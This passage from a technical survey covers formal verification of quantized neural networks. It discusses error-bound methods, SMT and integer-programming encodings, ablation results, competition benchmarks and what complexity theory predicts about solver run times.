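Bounds help most at small radii, where many images are robust by a wide margin. At radius 16 they no longer help, but gradient search finds attacks on many of the images. Huang and colleagues observe that the hardest cases seem to lie near the largest radius at which an image is still robust.

### Properties with wide margins

The extra splits matter only if a property's margin is small compared with the rounding error. Suppose each output of the quantized network differs from its exact-arithmetic value by at most e. Then, as with two precisions, an output that leads another by more than 2e in exact arithmetic also leads it in the quantized network. Branch-and-bound can prove such a lead by analysing the exact-arithmetic network and splitting only on its phases. This takes at most 2^n final cases for n ReLUs, or 3^n for n clamps,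 so quantization adds no cases.

This requires a reasonably small e. The simple bound in the previous section gave an error of about 48 after three layers with average weights of 0.1. On an 8-bit output, the correct label would then need to lead by more than 96 out of 255.

Several verifiers compute tighter error bounds. *QEBVerif* (2022) first bounds the difference between the original and quantized networks layer by layer, and solves an integer program only if these bounds are too loose. Clamps complicate the first stage. A ReLU neuron has three possible states (always active, always inactive or unstable), while a clamp has six because it bends twice. QEBVerif therefore has to distinguish 18 combinations for each pair of corresponding neurons, compared with nine for two ReLU networks.

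Debbas and colleagues calculate their bounds in a single pass, without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, their fastest method ran nearly 300 times faster on average than QEBVerif's symbolic method.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same two-stage approach to attacks that flip bits in the stored weights. Its verifier, BFAVerifier, first computes bounds that cover every possible flip. If these bounds do not prove the network safe, it solves an equivalent integer program.

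Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use margins while the network is running. For each label, their tool CoMPAQt computes the largest lead the quantized network can give that label on any input to which the original network assigns a different label. If the lead on an actual input is larger than this, both networks must output the same label. Otherwise, the system tries a network with more bits.

CoMPAQt encloses the 256 steps of an 8-bit neuron in a parallelogram that allows an error of half a step in either direction, instead of encoding each step. Where a looser shape would lose too much precision, it encodes the bends of the clamp exactly. The relaxation can make the threshold higher than necessary, which sends more inputs to larger networks but never causes a wrong match.

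In Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's experiments, CoMPAQt guaranteed the original network's label on every input while reducing computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. However, it represents the original network with MIPVerify's constraints, which model the network in exact arithmetic. The guarantee therefore does not cover the floating-point rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exploited.

Training can also widen the margins. Lechner and colleagues trained 8-bit networks to keep their interval bounds tight and verified them with a limit of 20 seconds per image. They certified 95.6% of the MNIST test digits and 59.8% of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images against changes of up to four brightness levels.

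Splitting contributed little to these results. At this radius, bounds and gradient search alone left 3.51% of the digits and 19.23% of the clothing images undecided, and adding splits reduced these to 3.47% and 18.51%. This fits the example in which splitting barely tightened the bounds, although 20 seconds is also little time to split hundreds of pixels.

The method performed much worse on CIFAR-10 photographs. One network classified 83.1% of the images correctly, but Lechner and colleagues could not certify any of them, even for changes of one brightness level. Another reached 34.1% certified accuracy at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy was only 39.6%. They traced the problem to the clamp. During training, the interval bounds of many neurons reached the lowest or highest representable value even though the neurons' actual values did not, and the gradient at those limits is 0.

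## What solver measurements show about the hardness

Early verifiers for quantized networks handled much smaller networks than verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues suggested in 2021 that their PSPACE-hardness theorem partly explains this gap. Their own experiments point instead to how a verifier encodes the network.

### The 2021 experiment

The experiment used 6-bit networks with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and ten outputs. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, the verifier had to determine whether the label stays correct when each pixel changes by at most ε levels. With ε = 4, there are up to 10^748 possible images around each original.

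The verifier was Boolector, an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which accepts formulas containing arithmetic on words. It first tries a quick local search for a solution. If that fails, it translates the formula into operations on single bits (bit-blasting) and passes the result to a satisfiability solver. The baseline was an encoding by Giacobbe and colleagues, which writes the whole network and the property as one formula. Henzinger and colleagues simplified this formula in three ways:

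- **Clamps:** Interval analysis bounds each neuron's value before the clamp. If the value cannot reach one of the clamp's two bends, the formula leaves out that case. In the first section's example, the shifted sum lay between 5 and 7 and the limits were 0 and 15, so the whole clamp disappears.
- **Sums:** For a sum of n products of k-bit numbers, the baseline reserves 2k + log₂ n + 1 bits. The new encoding reserves only as many as the bounds require. If a 4-bit neuron with two inputs has sums between 23 and 31, 6 bits are enough instead of 10.
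- **Multiplications:** If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula computes 3x once and shifts it one place to the left.

The printed rule for dropping a whole clamp has a misprint. It requires the upper bound to be at least 0 and the lower bound to be at most 2^N − 1, so it would wrongly drop the clamp for a 4-bit neuron whose values range from −5 to 20. The correct rule requires the lower bound to be at least 0 and the upper bound to be at most 2^N − 1.

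The number of solved MNIST images rose sharply, especially at the larger radii. Lingeling and CaDiCaL are the satisfiability solvers behind Boolector:

| Radius | Images | Baseline with Lingeling | Baseline with CaDiCaL | New encoding with CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the new encoding solved 194 of 264 cases, compared with 52 for the baseline with CaDiCaL.

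Over all MNIST radii, the median time for a solved image fell from 2,798 to 5 and the mean from 3,931 to 90. Henzinger and colleagues give no unit, but it must be seconds, because 318 solved images at a mean of 90 seconds take about eight hours, and they report a total of 7.9 hours. The medians probably understate the improvement, because the baseline's median covers only the 115 images it solved, 92 of them at radius 1.

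Part of the progress came from changing the solver. Replacing Lingeling with CaDiCaL while keeping the old encoding raised the number of solved images from 63 to 115 and cut the median time by a factor of three.

### Which simplification mattered

Henzinger and colleagues then repeated the MNIST test with one technique switched off at a time. The last column divides the total time by the number of solved images:

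| Encoding | Solved, out of 391 | Total time on solved images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| all techniques | 318 | 7.9 hours | 89 seconds |
| without shared multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours | 88 seconds |
| without shorter sums | 315 | 5.1 hours | 58 seconds |
| without simplified clamps | 88 | 83.2 hours | 57 minutes |
| without interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 hours | 71 minutes |

Almost all of the gain came from simplifying clamps. Interval analysis matters so much because it supplies the bounds that this step needs. The other two techniques may even hurt performance on their own, since the solver without simplified clamps solved fewer images than the baseline, which solved 115. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these techniques add dependencies between variables, which make Boolector's local search less effective.

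Verifiers for exact arithmetic already used interval bounds to remove unnecessary case distinctions, so much of the improvement came from applying a known technique to quantized networks.

The PSPACE-hardness theorem cannot explain why only 1 image was solved at radius 4 with one encoding and 54 with the other. Both encodings describe the same 6-bit network and robustness property, so the verification problem is the same for both, and it is in NP. The experiment does not show why 43 images at radius 4 remained unsolved.

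Adding bounds on the neurons can similarly speed up integer programming. Huang and colleagues tested a small convolutional digit classifier at radius 4, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. Without the bounds, their integer program timed out on 94 of 100 images. With them, it solved all 100, and the total time fell from 28,235 to 222 seconds, counting each timeout as 300 seconds.

The choice of variables also affects solving time. On a classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons at radius 8, *QVIP* timed out on all 100 images, while the integer program of Huang and colleagues timed out on only seven, even without additional bounds. They attribute much of the difference to not using a separate variable for each possible output value, as QVIP does. The comparison is only rough, because QVIP supports a simpler form of quantization and the two networks had somewhat different weights.

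### The effect of word width

Networks with wider words take longer to verify. Henzinger and colleagues cite a finding by Giacobbe and colleagues that omitting the lowest bit of every variable halves the solver's run time on average. If every additional bit doubled the time, a 16-bit network would take about a thousand times as long as a 6-bit one.

The tests covered only 6 to 10 bits, a range in which polynomial growth can look much like exponential growth. If the time were proportional to the fifth power of the width, removing one bit would divide it by between 1.7 and 2.2 throughout this range. The measurements therefore cannot show whether the growth is exponential. Removing a bit also produces a different network, which may be robust on different images, so some of the time saved could come from easier questions.

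Some bits make verification harder than others. Shortening the sums removed several bits from many words but hardly changed the number of solved images, probably because the inputs already determine those bits, so removing them leaves the solver with just as many possibilities. By contrast, removing the lowest bit of every pixel reduces the number of possible inputs.

Even writing out the bits becomes impractical for very long words, as in the first section's million-bit formula x + y ≠ y + x. The difficulty there comes from bit-blasting rather than the question itself, because a solver with a rule that addition is commutative can immediately determine that the formula is unsatisfiable at any width. Bit-blasting is manageable at the widths used in deployed networks. Multiplying two words by the school method takes 36 single-bit products at a width of 6 and 64 at a width of 8.

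Huang and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard's observation that verifiers have scaled even worse on binarized networks, whose weights and neuron values are −1 or 1, than on real-valued ones. This is further evidence that bit width is not the main obstacle, because if it were, these one-bit networks should be the easiest to verify. The single jump in each neuron's output is enough to make a linear relaxation loose.

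*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) encodes verification as a single optimization problem that also chooses the wrong label, instead of a separate problem for each wrong label.

### How large the verified networks are

Huang and colleagues' largest digit classifier has two hidden layers of 512 neurons each and about 670,000 parameters, nearly 13 times as many as the network from 2021. They quantized it to 8-bit integers using the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

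For other kinds of networks, the best comparison comes from the annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks. Only one lists quantized networks, which are binarized classifiers for traffic signs.

The table shows what complete verifiers achieved. The competition results are those of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, which combines fast linear bounds with branch-and-bound:

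| Network | Arithmetic | Parameters | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits, 2021 | 6 bits | 52,650 | 54 of 97 at radius 4 |
| digits, Huang and colleagues' largest | 8 bits | about 670,000 | 89 of 100 at radius 4, 18 of 100 at radius 8 |
| traffic signs | 1 bit | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 43 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | not quantized | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, photographs | not quantized | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

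The traffic-sign result provides little evidence about proofs, because all 43 solved cases were counterexamples. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in no case, and no other tool scored. The result shows that searching for attacks works on networks with more than a million parameters, but this is a much easier task than ruling attacks out.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. VGGNet16 has about 200 times as many as the largest 8-bit network in the table, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The CIFAR-100 networks are about four to six times as large as the 8-bit network, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their cases unsolved. The benchmark's cases were harder than average because the team that proposed it had removed every image that simple bounds could verify.

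Even the two classifiers of digits are hard to compare, because the same radius can represent different changes in brightness. With 6-bit pixels, a change of 4 levels covers about 6% of the brightness range, but with 8-bit pixels it covers only 1.6%.

The tools for networks without quantization also have weaker guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues report counterexamples that violated the property on one computer but not on another because of floating-point rounding. They therefore scored the competition both exactly and with a tolerance of 10^(−6). On the CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs, and 19 of these counted as wrong when scored with the tolerance. Networks that use only integers avoid this rounding problem.

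The most direct evidence of additional difficulty comes from Huang and colleagues, who tried to verify four networks that classify digits before and after quantization. Unlike the table, this comparison keeps the architecture the same. More cases remained undecided for the quantized versions, from which they conclude that these might be harder to verify. Rounding creates additional case distinctions in branch-and-bound, which could explain the increase, but so could less mature tools.

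More computing time helped little on the largest 8-bit network. When Huang and colleagues raised the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes per image, the number of undecided images fell from 15 to 11 at radius 4 and from 87 to 82 at radius 8, and did not change at radii 12 and 16. Using 20 parallel threads for the integer program and the bounds improved efficiency by less than 10%.

The competition figures may already be out of date, because *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next results to be presented on July 24 and 25, 2026.

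### What complexity classes predict about run time

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It doesn't say which instances are hard, or how large they have to be before the problem becomes impractical.

Even instances built like those in a hardness proof can be easy. For one benchmark in the 2025 competition, Edoardo Manino converted 100 random 3SAT formulas into networks, much as the reduction in the second section does. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, so the largest network could have 700 hidden neurons and 2^700 conceivable activation patterns. Three tools solved every instance, although the competition's rules allowed at most 216 seconds per instance on average.

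Another tool, PyRAT, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. This fits the first section's point that reachability has short certificates, while safety may not.

Verification of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance networks from earlier sections, has also become much faster, although the general problem is still NP-complete. The original verification took between seconds and days per case, and some cases never finished. In 2025, three tools each solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Faster hardware contributed to the speedup.

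Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its ReLU neurons are unstable. The network's outputs, the property and the correct answer stay the same. nnenum solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases but only 24 of the 220 in the Relusplitter benchmark, which includes rewritten ACAS Xu networks alongside larger ones. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220. The 2021 ablation shows the same dependence, since the solver became faster when it had fewer clamps to consider.

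Verifying networks with exponentially long words and bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard, so unless NP equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can translate all such problems into satisfiability formulas. A verifier that relies on bit-blasting must therefore produce formulas of more than polynomial length for some of them, however good its satisfiability solver is. With a fixed width of 8 bits, the translation takes polynomial time, and the difficulty lies entirely in solving the formula.

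To test whether PSPACE-hardness affects run times, researchers would have to time solvers on a family of problems with bitwise properties and increasing bit widths. They could use the networks from the TQBF reduction, adding one universal variable at each step, though ten universal variables already require 1,024-bit words. The experiments by Giacobbe, Henzinger, Huang and their colleagues instead tested robustness at widths of at most 10 bits.
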